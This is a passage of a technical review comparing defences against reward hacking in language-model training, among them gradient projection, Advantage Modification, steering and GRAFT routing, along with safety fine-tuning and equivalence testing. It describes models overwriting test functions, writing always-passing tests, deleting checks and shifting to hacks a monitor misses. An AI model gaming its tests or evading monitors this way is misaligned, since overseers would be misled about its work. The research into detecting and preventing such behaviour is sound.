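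When the reward came from fixed rules instead of a judge, the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%. On a separate instruction-following task, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method's strength at every model size. Gradient regularisation still performed best, though for the two smaller models it led the KL penalty by less than two percentage points.

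### Keeping only trusted gradient directions

Trusted-direction projection, by Deng and colleagues, restricts the gradient's direction. They first compared a run that learned to hack with one that didn't, measuring how closely the main direction of each run's total weight change at step 20 matched that at step 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run. In some layers of the hacking run it fell below 0.1.

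Deng and colleagues conclude that hacking emerges when training drifts away from a stable path. The drift could also be an effect of hacking, since a model that switches from solving problems to using a shortcut is learning something different. They tested whether the drift contributes to hacking by preventing it.

The trusted directions are the K strongest output directions, u₁ to u_K, from the SVD of a short supervised run on clean data. With σ₁ to σ_K as their strengths, the method replaces the gradient G of each weight matrix with

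G' = Σ αᵢuᵢ(uᵢᵀG), where αᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K)

If K is 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1, the update keeps 75% of the gradient's component along the first direction, 25% of its component along the second, and nothing else. If K is 1, the update keeps the whole component along the single trusted direction.

In the experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 24,000 maths problems, with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward seen in training rose to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, mostly through the loophole. The true reward is the reward the model earns when tested without the loophole.

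| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

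Sharpness-aware minimisation is another method that favours flat regions. All the methods reached a similar peak, but only gradient projection was still near it after two epochs. It clearly did better, though part of its advantage may come from delaying reward hacking, since the versions with five and ten directions avoided the loophole only until about step 200.

The experiment doesn't compare the method with projection onto an equally large random subspace, or with versions of the rival methods that also use the clean data. Limiting every weight matrix to at most ten output directions might slow the discovery of a shortcut, whichever directions were chosen. Deng and colleagues also report one figure per method and don't say how many seeds they used.

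Gradient regularisation did much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. Deng and colleagues don't describe tuning its strength, so they may have used a poor setting. The method may also be unable to stop a model from exploiting this kind of loophole. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could even encourage hacking if the faulty reward has a wide, flat peak, and a shortcut that works reliably on every problem might create one.

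### Activation projection against a change in the reward

Projection did much worse in another experiment, which applied it to activations. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also trained models on programming problems and let them overwrite `run_tests()`. The smaller models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to cheat from the first step but wrote tests that their own solutions failed. They then switched to honest attempts for about 15 steps, solved few problems, and returned to cheating with tests that only printed something, so they always passed.

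To find a direction that represents taking shortcuts, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In one pair, the speaker of the first sentence closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, and the speaker of the second fixes the underlying problem. They computed the direction as a difference of means from 60 such pairs.

Their projection method uses this direction while the model generates its training answers. Whenever the activations have a positive component along the direction, the method subtracts that component. The new method, Advantage Modification, leaves the activations alone and uses the direction to score each answer. It calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score exceeds the average for its group. If z is positive, it reduces the reward r in one of two ways:

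- Additive: r' = r − αz
- Multiplicative: r' = r × (1 − α × s(z)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

GRPO then calculates advantages from the reduced rewards. Wu and Tang also tested a plain penalty based on an AI judge. In their results, "solved" means the share of test problems that the model solved when it couldn't change the tests.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacked / solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked / solved |
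|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Activation projection | 72.3% / 6.1% | 53.4% / 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |

The multiplicative version did best on both models, and activation projection was the worst of the four interventions at preventing hacks. But the additive version was only slightly better than projection at preventing hacks, and it solved fewer problems on Phi-4-mini. The additive and multiplicative versions use the same score in the reward, so the score alone can't explain the multiplicative version's success.

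The size of the penalty probably explains the difference between the additive and multiplicative versions. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and honest code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. With α = 2, as in the main experiment, and a hack with z = 1, for which s(z) is about 0.73, the additive version reduces the hack's reward to 1.5, so hacking still earns more than an honest failure. The multiplicative version reduces it to about −1.6.

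More generally, s(z) is above one half whenever z is positive, so with α = 2 the multiplicative version turns every positive reward it acts on into a negative one. With α = 1, it would leave the same hack with about 0.9 points. This fits the results on Phi-4-mini, where the hack rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. The version that worked was a penalty large enough that hacking no longer earned a positive reward, although Wu and Tang describe the method as a discount on the training signal. In the failed run with the 90% accurate monitor in *Steering RL Training*, the penalty was too small.

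#### Tuning and seeds

Wu and Tang chose α = 2 from tests on Phi-4-mini, so the 24.9% comes from the model they tuned on. They don't report a similar search for the projection, which could have removed more of the direction or acted on other layers. They deliberately asked the judge a general question about whether an answer exploited the evaluator, and it might have caught more hacks with a more specific one. The Llama result is a better test of α = 2 because they reused the value from Phi-4-mini. They later tried Advantage Modification on two Qwen models, where the multiplicative version reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%. They didn't run the projection or the judge on those models.

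Five seeds support the pattern of cheating, retreating and cheating again, but Wu and Tang don't say how many they used to compare methods. If each figure comes from a single run, the seven-point lead over the judge on Phi-4-mini could easily be chance. The 47-point lead over the projection is harder to attribute to chance, especially as a similar gap appears on Llama.

#### Where the score comes from

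The description of the method is also puzzling, because Advantage Modification would do nothing if it worked as described. The score comes from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In these models, activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the score can't reflect the answer, which comes later. All 16 answers to a problem would get the same score, and every z would be zero.

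The reported scores differ between hacks and honest answers, so the code presumably reads them from somewhere in the answer, such as its last token. Anyone reproducing the method has to determine where first.

Wu and Tang checked whether the shortcut direction detects something specific to hacks. It scored 97.0 at separating hacks from other answers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57. They didn't train models with those other directions, so the scores are evidence that the shortcut direction detects hacks but don't show that the training gain depends on it.

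Wu and Tang think the projection fails because the model can learn to hack in ways that avoid the blocked direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when unwanted behaviour came back during a second pass through their data. Wu and Tang say the model can also learn to get around the judge penalty, because the penalty acts only at inference time. But it can't act only at inference time, because it changes the rewards that the model learns from.

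### Projection in a finished model

If learning around the projection is the problem, the same operation should work better on a model that is no longer training. Later work on dynamic steering, which changes activations only when they cross a threshold, provides some evidence. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, so that it could pass them only by cheating. They used labelled transcripts to find a direction u that separates reasoning about a hack from reasoning that rejects one. At every token of the model's reasoning, they then applied

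h' = h − max(0, h·u − τ)u

This caps the component along u at τ. With τ = 0, it is the same one-sided projection that Wu and Tang used. It reduced the hack rate from 27% to 10%, and the model still solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted problems. The hack rate fell by a much larger proportion than on Phi-4-mini, but the models, tasks and directions also differed.

Two simpler methods did at least as well as the projection. Subtracting a fixed multiple of u from every token reduced hacking to between 0% and 3%, depending on the strength, and a prompt listing principles against reward hacking reduced it to 2%. The projection could match them with a threshold below zero, such as −8, which gave 3%. There is no general reason to set the threshold at zero, because zero has no special meaning unless honest reasoning averages zero along u.

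Each rate comes from 30 tasks attempted twice, so 10% means six hacks in 60 attempts, with a 90% interval from 5% to 18%. The experiment can't rank methods that all fall between 0% and 5%. Meek and colleagues argue that steering should be more robust than a prompt. They found that the prompt lost most of its benefit when the user added one line telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. They didn't test the steered model with the same line, so the result doesn't show that steering is more robust.

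### Routing hacks into parameters that can be deleted

A more elaborate method is easier to justify when the monitor consistently misses one kind of hack. The 90% accurate monitor made random errors, so every kind of hack had the same chance of being caught. If a monitor never recognises a particular hack, that hack keeps its full reward, however large the penalty. The penalty then makes the other hacks not worth using, which pushes the model towards the one the monitor misses.

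GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning, uses the monitor without changing any rewards. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapt gradient routing to reinforcement learning as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Neither has any effect at the start.
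2. Generate answers with both adapters switched on, and reward them in the usual way, including for hacks.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, update only the forget adapter. Otherwise, update both.
4. At each step, also train the retain adapter by itself in an anchor environment, a similar setting without a loophole.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

Step 3 doubles the update to the forget adapter for flagged answers. Without the doubling, hacks would have less influence on training than other answers, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty. Adam's rescaling would normally cancel much of the doubling, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the size the gradient would have had without routing.

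GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose eight of 16 answers are flagged as hacks and get a reward of 1, two are correct and also get 1, and six fail and get 0. The group's mean reward is 0.625. The retain adapter trains only on the eight unflagged answers, and their rewards minus 0.625 add up to −3, so training would on balance push the adapter away from its own answers. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean reward of the unflagged answers, 0.25, so the differences add up to zero.

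#### The test with a blind spot

The main experiment uses a number puzzle. The model might have to combine 44, 19 and 35 to make 98, using each number once. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes that test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the check that it used each number once, or changing the puzzle. The monitor detects only the tests that always pass.

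Ward and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-8B that hacked 4.7% of the time. A penalty stopped it from writing tests that always pass, but it learned to delete the check on the numbers instead, and did so in about 26% of its answers. The monitor detected no hacks. With GRAFT, the final hack rate was 1.6%, and the model solved 79.2% of puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible, up from 60.2% before training.

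The most useful control trained both adapters on every answer, ignoring the monitor, and then deleted one. It used the same anchor environment and learning rate as GRAFT, and its models solved about as many puzzles as GRAFT's, but they hacked about 22% of the time. The extra neurons, the anchor environment and the deletion are therefore not enough to explain GRAFT's low hack rate without the routing.

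The comparison with the penalty is less controlled. Ward and colleagues chose each method's learning rate from results that a developer could observe, which gave the penalty a rate three times GRAFT's. They did try several penalty sizes, with similar results. They ran GRAFT with eight seeds and each baseline with three.

The anchor environment gives GRAFT extra clean training that the penalty runs didn't have, but it seems unnecessary for this puzzle. Without it, GRAFT's hack rate was 0.4% and the model solved 77.8% of puzzles. Training only in the anchor environment also avoided hacking but hardly improved the model's performance on the puzzle. The anchor mattered more in six small environments with a 135-million-parameter model. Without it, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of them and below the starting model's in another.

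#### Why the unseen hacks disappear

GRAFT's training rule treats an undetected hack like any other successful answer and updates both adapters, so something else in the process must keep such hacks out of the final model. With both adapters on, the model used tests that always pass in up to 38% of its answers, and the other hacks never became common. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning the reward with one hack gains little from discovering another. A penalty takes that reward away, so the model has more to gain from finding the undetected hacks.

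This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the small environments the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training and GRAFT still removed them. Another possibility is absorption, as in earlier gradient routing, where the forget adapter takes up most of what the model learns from an undetected hack. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak.

GRAFT doesn't always work or outperform simpler methods. In one small environment, the final model hacked about 60% of the time when the hacks that the monitor could and couldn't detect were swapped. In a sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every prompt and never produced correct answers to learn from, and a penalty did slightly better than GRAFT on the intended task. When Ward and colleagues allowed cheating on only half of the number puzzles, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both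 measures. They chose settings in which penalties fail, so their experiments don't show how often developers would face this problem.

Another experiment tested a version of GRAFT for supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt told the trained models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the 99 tasks, while the version without routing cheated on about 80%. Without that prompt, the models from most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

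### No direct test of routing against gradient projection

The GRAFT paper, including its appendices, does not compare its routing method with removing an estimated hacking direction from the gradient. Routing is itself a simple gradient projection, but onto chosen parameters. The closest method the paper tests is preventative steering, which adds a hacking direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. Ward and colleagues also mention a separate experiment that uses steering vectors to set up the two adapters.

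A basic projection might fail in the puzzle experiment. Suppose a developer averaged the gradients of flagged answers and projected that direction out of every update. If this worked, the model would stop learning to write tests that always pass, but the hacks that the monitor misses would then be the easiest way to earn reward, as they are under a penalty. The projection would help only if the direction it removed also covered those hacks.

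Trusted-direction projection might avoid this problem because it doesn't need examples of hacks. It does need clean data, and GRAFT's anchor environment could supply that. A researcher could therefore compare the two methods with the same clean data, but nobody appears to have done so. The comparisons that do exist gave the competing methods different information in several cases:

| Task | Better result | Worse result | Information used |
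|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting tests, Qwen3-4B | Penalty: about 0% hacks | Screening: 0.9% | Same perfect monitor |
| Maths with an AI judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gradient regularisation: 41.0% accuracy | KL penalty: 24.2% | No monitor for either |
| Maths with a loophole, Qwen2.5-3B | Gradient projection: true reward of 0.51–0.53 after two epochs | Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation: 0.00 | Clean data for the projection only |
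| Overwriting tests, Phi-4-mini | Multiplicative Advantage Modification: 24.9% hacks | Judge penalty: 31.6%; activation projection: 72.3% | Same direction for the new method and the projection; separate AI judge for the penalty |
| Corrupted tests, Qwen3.5-27B, no training | Fixed subtraction: 0–3% hacks; prompt: 2% | One-sided activation projection: 10% | Same direction for the subtraction and the projection; written principles for the prompt |
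| Number puzzle, Qwen3-8B | GRAFT: 1.6% hacks | Penalty: about 26%; GRAFT without routing: about 22% | Same flawed monitor for GRAFT and the penalty, none without routing; anchor environment for both GRAFT versions |

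## When projection is the complicated method

When a developer wants a model to learn a customer's task while staying safe, the simplest method is to add the two losses, perhaps with a larger weight on one, and train on the total. Gradient projection is more complicated because it needs a separate gradient for each loss and a rule for combining them. Subtracting one direction is still simpler than using an adversarial network or a second set of adapters.

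### PCGrad and the plain sum

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is a widely used rule of this kind. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for networks that learn several tasks together. Like A-GEM, it acts only when two gradients have a negative dot product, but it changes both gradients rather than only the new task's. It removes from each gradient its component along the other, then adds the results.

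Take g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), whose dot product is −4. The projected gradients are

g₁' = g₁ + 2g₂ = (2, 2)

g₂' = g₂ + 0.25g₁ = (0, 1)

A small step lowers each loss at a rate given by the dot product of that loss's gradient with the combined one:

| | Plain sum | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gradient | (3, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Fall in the first loss | 12 | 8 |
| Fall in the second loss | −2 (a rise) | 1 |
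| Fall in the total | 10 | 9 |

When the gradients are simply added, the task with the longer gradient improves and the other gets worse. With PCGrad both improve, although the total loss falls more slowly. Yu and colleagues prove that a PCGrad step can still reach a lower total loss than a step along the plain sum if the gradients conflict strongly and differ in length, the loss is highly curved, and the step is large. Under those conditions, following the plain sum can overshoot. In their reinforcement learning experiments, PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points.

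PCGrad's step in the example equals 1.25g₁ + 3g₂, so a weighted sum with those weights would produce the same step without any projection. But PCGrad recalculates the weights at every step, while a developer using a weighted sum normally fixes them in advance.

PCGrad can also stall when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), both projections are zero and training stops, though the plain sum could still make progress. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. With three or more tasks, the result depends on the order of the projections, so PCGrad picks the order at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this randomness is important for good results, and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always be right.

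### The 2022 re-examinations

Two groups checked in 2022 whether PCGrad and similar methods beat a well-tuned sum of the task losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*) left every task's weight at 1 and instead tuned the standard defences against overfitting. Their tests included recognising 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities and learning 10 or 50 simulated robot tasks. On the photographs, every method could use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and one of three strengths of penalty on large parameters. They chose models on validation data and reported results on test data.

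No method consistently beat the plain sum. On the photographs, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data, because it computed a full gradient for each of the 40 attributes. On the 50 robot tasks, a plain run took roughly 15 hours and a PCGrad run more than a week. PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. Kurin and colleagues suspect the plain sum did much worse in the original PCGrad experiments because those runs didn't normalise the rewards. Their evidence for a tie on the photographs is limited because it rests on overlapping intervals from three runs.

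In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained small models to translate English into two languages, and tuned the task weights by varying the share of examples from each language. They trained 54 models per language pair, one for each combination of nine mixes and six learning rates, and drew a curve of the best trade-offs among them. They trained PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods with the same batch size and number of steps, and chose from the same learning rates.

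With French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method fell on the curve rather than beyond it. In most of these runs, the methods barely changed the two languages' weights during training, so they behaved much like a fixed weighted sum. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Using that time to train a larger model with an ordinary weighted sum improved both translations.

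Xin and colleagues also ran the photograph task, trying nine learning rates and seven penalties on large parameters. The test error was 9.23% for the weighted sum and 9.35% for PCGrad. Published errors for the same task ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for the sum and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad, both far wider than the gap between the two methods. In the translation experiments, the choice of three learning rates to try caused six to seven times as much variation as the choice of seed. Extra seeds alone would not reveal that a baseline had a poor learning rate.

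The two groups disagree about why projection had seemed to help. Kurin and colleagues think it acts as regularisation, reducing overfitting. When they removed the penalty and dropout, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the specialised methods, but it matched them if training stopped earlier. They prove that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights on the losses, at random when there are more than two tasks, and that kind of noise can reduce overfitting. They also tested GradDrop, which masks gradient entries whose signs conflict. Masking entries regardless of sign worked about as well, which counts against the idea that these methods help by resolving conflicts.

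Xin and colleagues doubt the regularisation account. Regularisation should help most with Romanian, which had only about 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. Yet a fixed mix of roughly 30:70 gave better test results on both languages than any specialised method. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and generalised worse. This result also conflicts with the idea that equal weights are generally good enough.

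In these older experiments, the largest translation model had 187 million parameters, and neither group studied the safety of language models. Safety researchers still use the same projection rule. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the user's gradient and the safety gradient conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and it picks at random which of the two to project. Frequent conflict is a reason to try projection, but the plain sum did well in 2022 on tasks chosen because they were expected to interfere.

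### Reward against safety cost

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent tries to earn reward while keeping some cost, such as a robot's excess speed, below a limit. The standard weighted-sum approach subtracts λ × (cost − limit) from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the cost is too high. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace λ with a method called PCRPO, which has three zones. With a limit of 100 and a slack of 20 on each side, it would work as follows:

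- Above 120, training only lowers the cost.
- Below 80, training only raises the reward.
- Between 80 and 120, training pursues both. If the reward and cost gradients conflict, PCRPO projects each away from the other and averages the results. Otherwise it averages the original gradients.

On a simulated hopping robot, PCRPO earned more reward than three established methods and stayed within the limit. On a four-legged one, its reward was comparable to the best and it again stayed within the limit, while the method with an adjustable λ exceeded it. This is evidence against one automatically tuned weighted sum. But PCRPO also uses zones, which that method lacks, and Gu and colleagues don't test the same zones with a plain average of the gradients.

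In the PCRPO paper, PCRPO does better than a method the paper calls PCGrad. As described there, that method projects only the cost gradient, whereas the original PCGrad of Yu and colleagues projects both gradients. With two objectives, PCRPO's update for conflicting gradients is half of the original PCGrad's, so the comparison is probably between projecting both gradients and projecting one.

Their theoretical argument is that projecting both gradients makes the combined gradient longer. In the earlier example, its length is about 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the plain sum, but a higher learning rate would also lengthen the step. When the gradients are nearly opposite, the projected gradients almost vanish.

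### Fine-tuning on data that may be harmful

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model face a similar conflict, since a few harmful examples in the customer's data can undo the model's safety training. The obvious remedy is to mix in examples of safe behaviour. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this remedy with SafeGrad. SafeGrad removes any component of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient with weight ρ. The customer's data had 1,000 examples, 5% to 25% of them harmful, and the defences that used safety data had 100 safety examples.

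With 5% harmful data, mixing left 3.1% of answers to harmful requests unsafe and SafeGrad left 3.3%. With 25% harmful data, mixing left 37.5% unsafe and SafeGrad left 4.2%. Accuracy on the customer's task was about 94% for both methods. On these figures, projection seems far better than the simple baseline.

However, SafeGrad changes the safety loss as well as the gradient's direction. It applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions on the safety examples, whereas mixing trains on the text of the safe answers. With 20% harmful data, 32.7% of answers were unsafe after mixing, 11.7% after SafeGrad with the ordinary text loss, and 4.4% after SafeGrad with the KL penalty. When Yi and colleagues cut the safety data to 10 examples, the text loss left 31.5% of answers unsafe even with projection, and the KL penalty left 4.6%.

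The amount of safety training differs too. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others makes about one example in 11 a safety example. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and, with ρ = 1, gives its gradient full weight. The natural control is SafeGrad without the projection, which is a weighted sum, and Yi and colleagues don't report one. The algebra shows what it would test. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's update is

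g_user + (ρ + |c| × |g_user|/|g_safe|) × g_safe

where c is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Yi and colleagues measured c = −0.05 with 25% harmful data. If the gradients are equally long, projection therefore raises the safety weight from 1 to only 1.05. If the customer's gradient is 40 times as long, the weight becomes 3. Because the KL gradient starts at zero, the larger figure is possible. Projection could be almost irrelevant here or it could matter a lot.

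### Emergent misalignment

Studies of emergent misalignment provide broader comparisons. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of subtly bad answers. One of their defences was Safe LoRA, a weight projection applied after training. It subtracts the untuned base model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights to get a difference V, then multiplies each adapter's weight change by VVᵀ/|V|. This keeps mainly the part of the change that lies along V. It isn't strictly a projection, because applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. Safe LoRA edits a layer only if the edited change would differ enough from the original.

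The alternatives to projection were adding a KL penalty and mixing in 5% harmless general examples. The first four columns below show the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions. The last column shows accuracy on an unrelated harmless task, arithmetic with the meanings of + and × swapped.

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
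| Safe LoRA | 2.2 | 19.7 | 5.8 | 15.6 | 28.6 |
| 5% harmless data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 29.4 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Safe LoRA reduced misalignment by about 45% on average, compared with 87% for the added data and 92% for the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues tried five settings each for Safe LoRA and the KL penalty and four for the added data, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They list a single seed, but the gap is large and appears on all four datasets. The simple methods also had drawbacks. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, and the added data raised the share of incoherent answers on the security dataset from 19% to 26%.

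The most direct test of gradient projection comes from Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each defence about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Their projection method removes the component of the task gradient that lies along the gradient on those examples. A KL penalty and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gave the two best trade-offs between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere. Safe LoRA did worst of the methods they plotted. Mixing the examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment, but this was partly due to the examples themselves, since a more varied safety dataset worked better.

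Azarbal and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the safety examples, whereas Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training task. That probably explains why the penalty failed on swapped arithmetic, where it discouraged the change the model had to learn.

In their other experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on greatest-common-divisor problems. Whenever a user in the data proposed an answer, it was correct, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The safety examples showed the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and willingness to disagree, but the 95% intervals from six seeds were wide. Safe LoRA did poorly again. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between the safety-trained and base weights captures refusal but may not capture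 honest disagreement.

None of these fine-tuning comparisons includes a lower learning rate as a rival, although it is cheaper than any of the defences.

### The cost of finding the weights

Defenders of projection can reply that a weighted sum is simple only after someone has found the weights. Xin and colleagues concede that their grid search takes too many runs for routine use. It took 54 runs per language pair, while PCGrad needed six, one for each learning rate. Azarbal and colleagues' projection had no strength setting to tune, and in the agreement experiment it beat the whole range of settings they plotted for the other methods.

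Projection only saves runs if it reaches the compromise the developer wants. A weighted sum with one arbitrary mix would also have needed only six runs. In the translation experiments, the ranking of the specialised methods changed with the importance given to each language, and a well-chosen mix was at least as good as any of them for every weighting. If a developer cares much more about safety than about the customer's task, a projection method that can't be tuned may give the wrong compromise. Many projection methods have settings to choose anyway, such as the slack in PCRPO and ρ in SafeGrad. A rough guess at ρ would do, though, because raising it from 0.5 to 100 only reduced unsafe answers from 4.4% to 3.4%.

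Projection may also require less data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the usual roles and projects the safety gradient away from directions that matter for general ability. It estimates those directions from a small reference set, which avoids retraining on large amounts of old data. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) object that a hard projection can also remove information the task needs, and they look for the closest safe update instead.

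Tuning loss weights and projecting gradients both take more compute as the number of objectives grows. With 40 tasks, nobody can try every combination of weights, but PCGrad may also be dozens of times slower than training on a weighted sum of the losses. With one task loss and one safety loss, projection adds little computation beyond a second gradient, and only one weight needs tuning. Kaczér and colleagues tried five values for it.

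## Comparisons that isolate the claimed mechanism

In the 2022 re-examinations, PCGrad and a tuned sum of losses reached similar scores, which was evidence against the idea that resolving conflicts between gradients improves training. But drawing a conclusion about causes from similar scores requires several assumptions, any of which could be false.

### The argument from a tie

Suppose a paper credits a new method's gain to one ingredient, the claimed mechanism, and a simple baseline then does equally well. The full argument against the mechanism has four premises:

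1. The baseline lacks the claimed mechanism.
2. Both methods had the same labels, data, compute and tuning.
3. The measure could have shown a difference.
4. The difference lies within a stated margin of zero, and isn't merely non-significant.

If all four hold, the mechanism adds little in this setting.

An ingredient that adds little beyond the baseline may still have an effect of its own. To test for that effect, a researcher has to remove the ingredient from the new method and run the rest. Results also depend on the setting. Data filtering is hard to beat when every label is correct, but gradient routing did better when some labels were missing.

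The first premise fails if the baseline also contains the claimed mechanism in a less obvious form. Activation ablation during training would be a bad baseline for gradient projection because it also projects gradients to some extent. If the two tied, the shared projection could explain both scores. In one of gradient routing's original experiments, on training with limited oversight, a later reanalysis found that a simple baseline with early stopping did about as well as routing. That tie meets the first premise because early stopping doesn't mask any gradients.

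Unequal labels break the second premise. A method that uses no labels makes a real contribution if it ties with a penalty that needs a label for every answer, because it makes those labels unnecessary. Unequal tuning is harder to see. Drug trials have a similar problem with doses, and FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns that a drug may seem less effective only because the trial used too little of it. Gradient projection is also sensitive to its settings. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, its results depended on which abilities the reference data covered and how often the experimenters recalculated the protected directions. Averaging mixed reference data into one direction gave 61.0% on an instruction-following test, while using two separate directions gave 63.4%. A rival method's lead of two points could come from that choice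 alone.

The third premise concerns assay sensitivity, the FDA guidance's term for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Two drugs look alike if neither works under the conditions of the trial. Two reward-hacking interventions also look alike if both bring the hack rate to 0%, although one might fail in a harder environment. Finding a difference proves that the trial was sensitive enough, but a tie doesn't, so a claim that two methods are equivalent needs other evidence. The experimenter can get it by, for example, including a deliberately weakened version of the method and checking that it scores worse.

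### Equivalence within a stated margin

The fourth premise fails most often because researchers treat a non-significant difference as no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a difference may be non-significant because it is negligible, or because the data are too few or too variable to detect a large one. An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero.

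The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would still be negligible. Let D be the observed difference between the two methods' means and SE its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in D. The two statistics are

t₁ = (D + m)/SE and t₂ = (D − m)/SE

A large positive t₁ rules out a true difference below −m, and a large negative t₂ rules out one above +m. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −m and +m gives the same result.

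Suppose two methods' average hack rates differ by 1 percentage point, the standard deviation between runs is 6 points for each, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. With five runs per method, the standard error is about 3.8 points and the 90% interval runs from −6.1 to 8.1. The difference isn't significant, but the researcher can't conclude that the methods are equivalent, because the data are compatible with a gap of 8 points. With 20 runs per method and the same averages, the interval shrinks to between −2.2 and 4.2, which is within the margin, so the researcher can conclude that they are equivalent. This calculation assumes roughly bell-shaped results, which is doubtful when the model discovers a loophole in only some runs.

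Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes four outcomes:

| | Within the margin | Not shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Not significantly different from zero | Equivalent | Undetermined |
| Significantly different from zero | Real but negligible difference | Difference, possibly large enough to matter |

Many reported ties between safety methods belong in the "undetermined" cell. Narrower margins require more runs. By Lakens's calculations, an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero takes 28 runs per method with a margin of 0.8 standard deviations, and 70 with a margin of 0.5.

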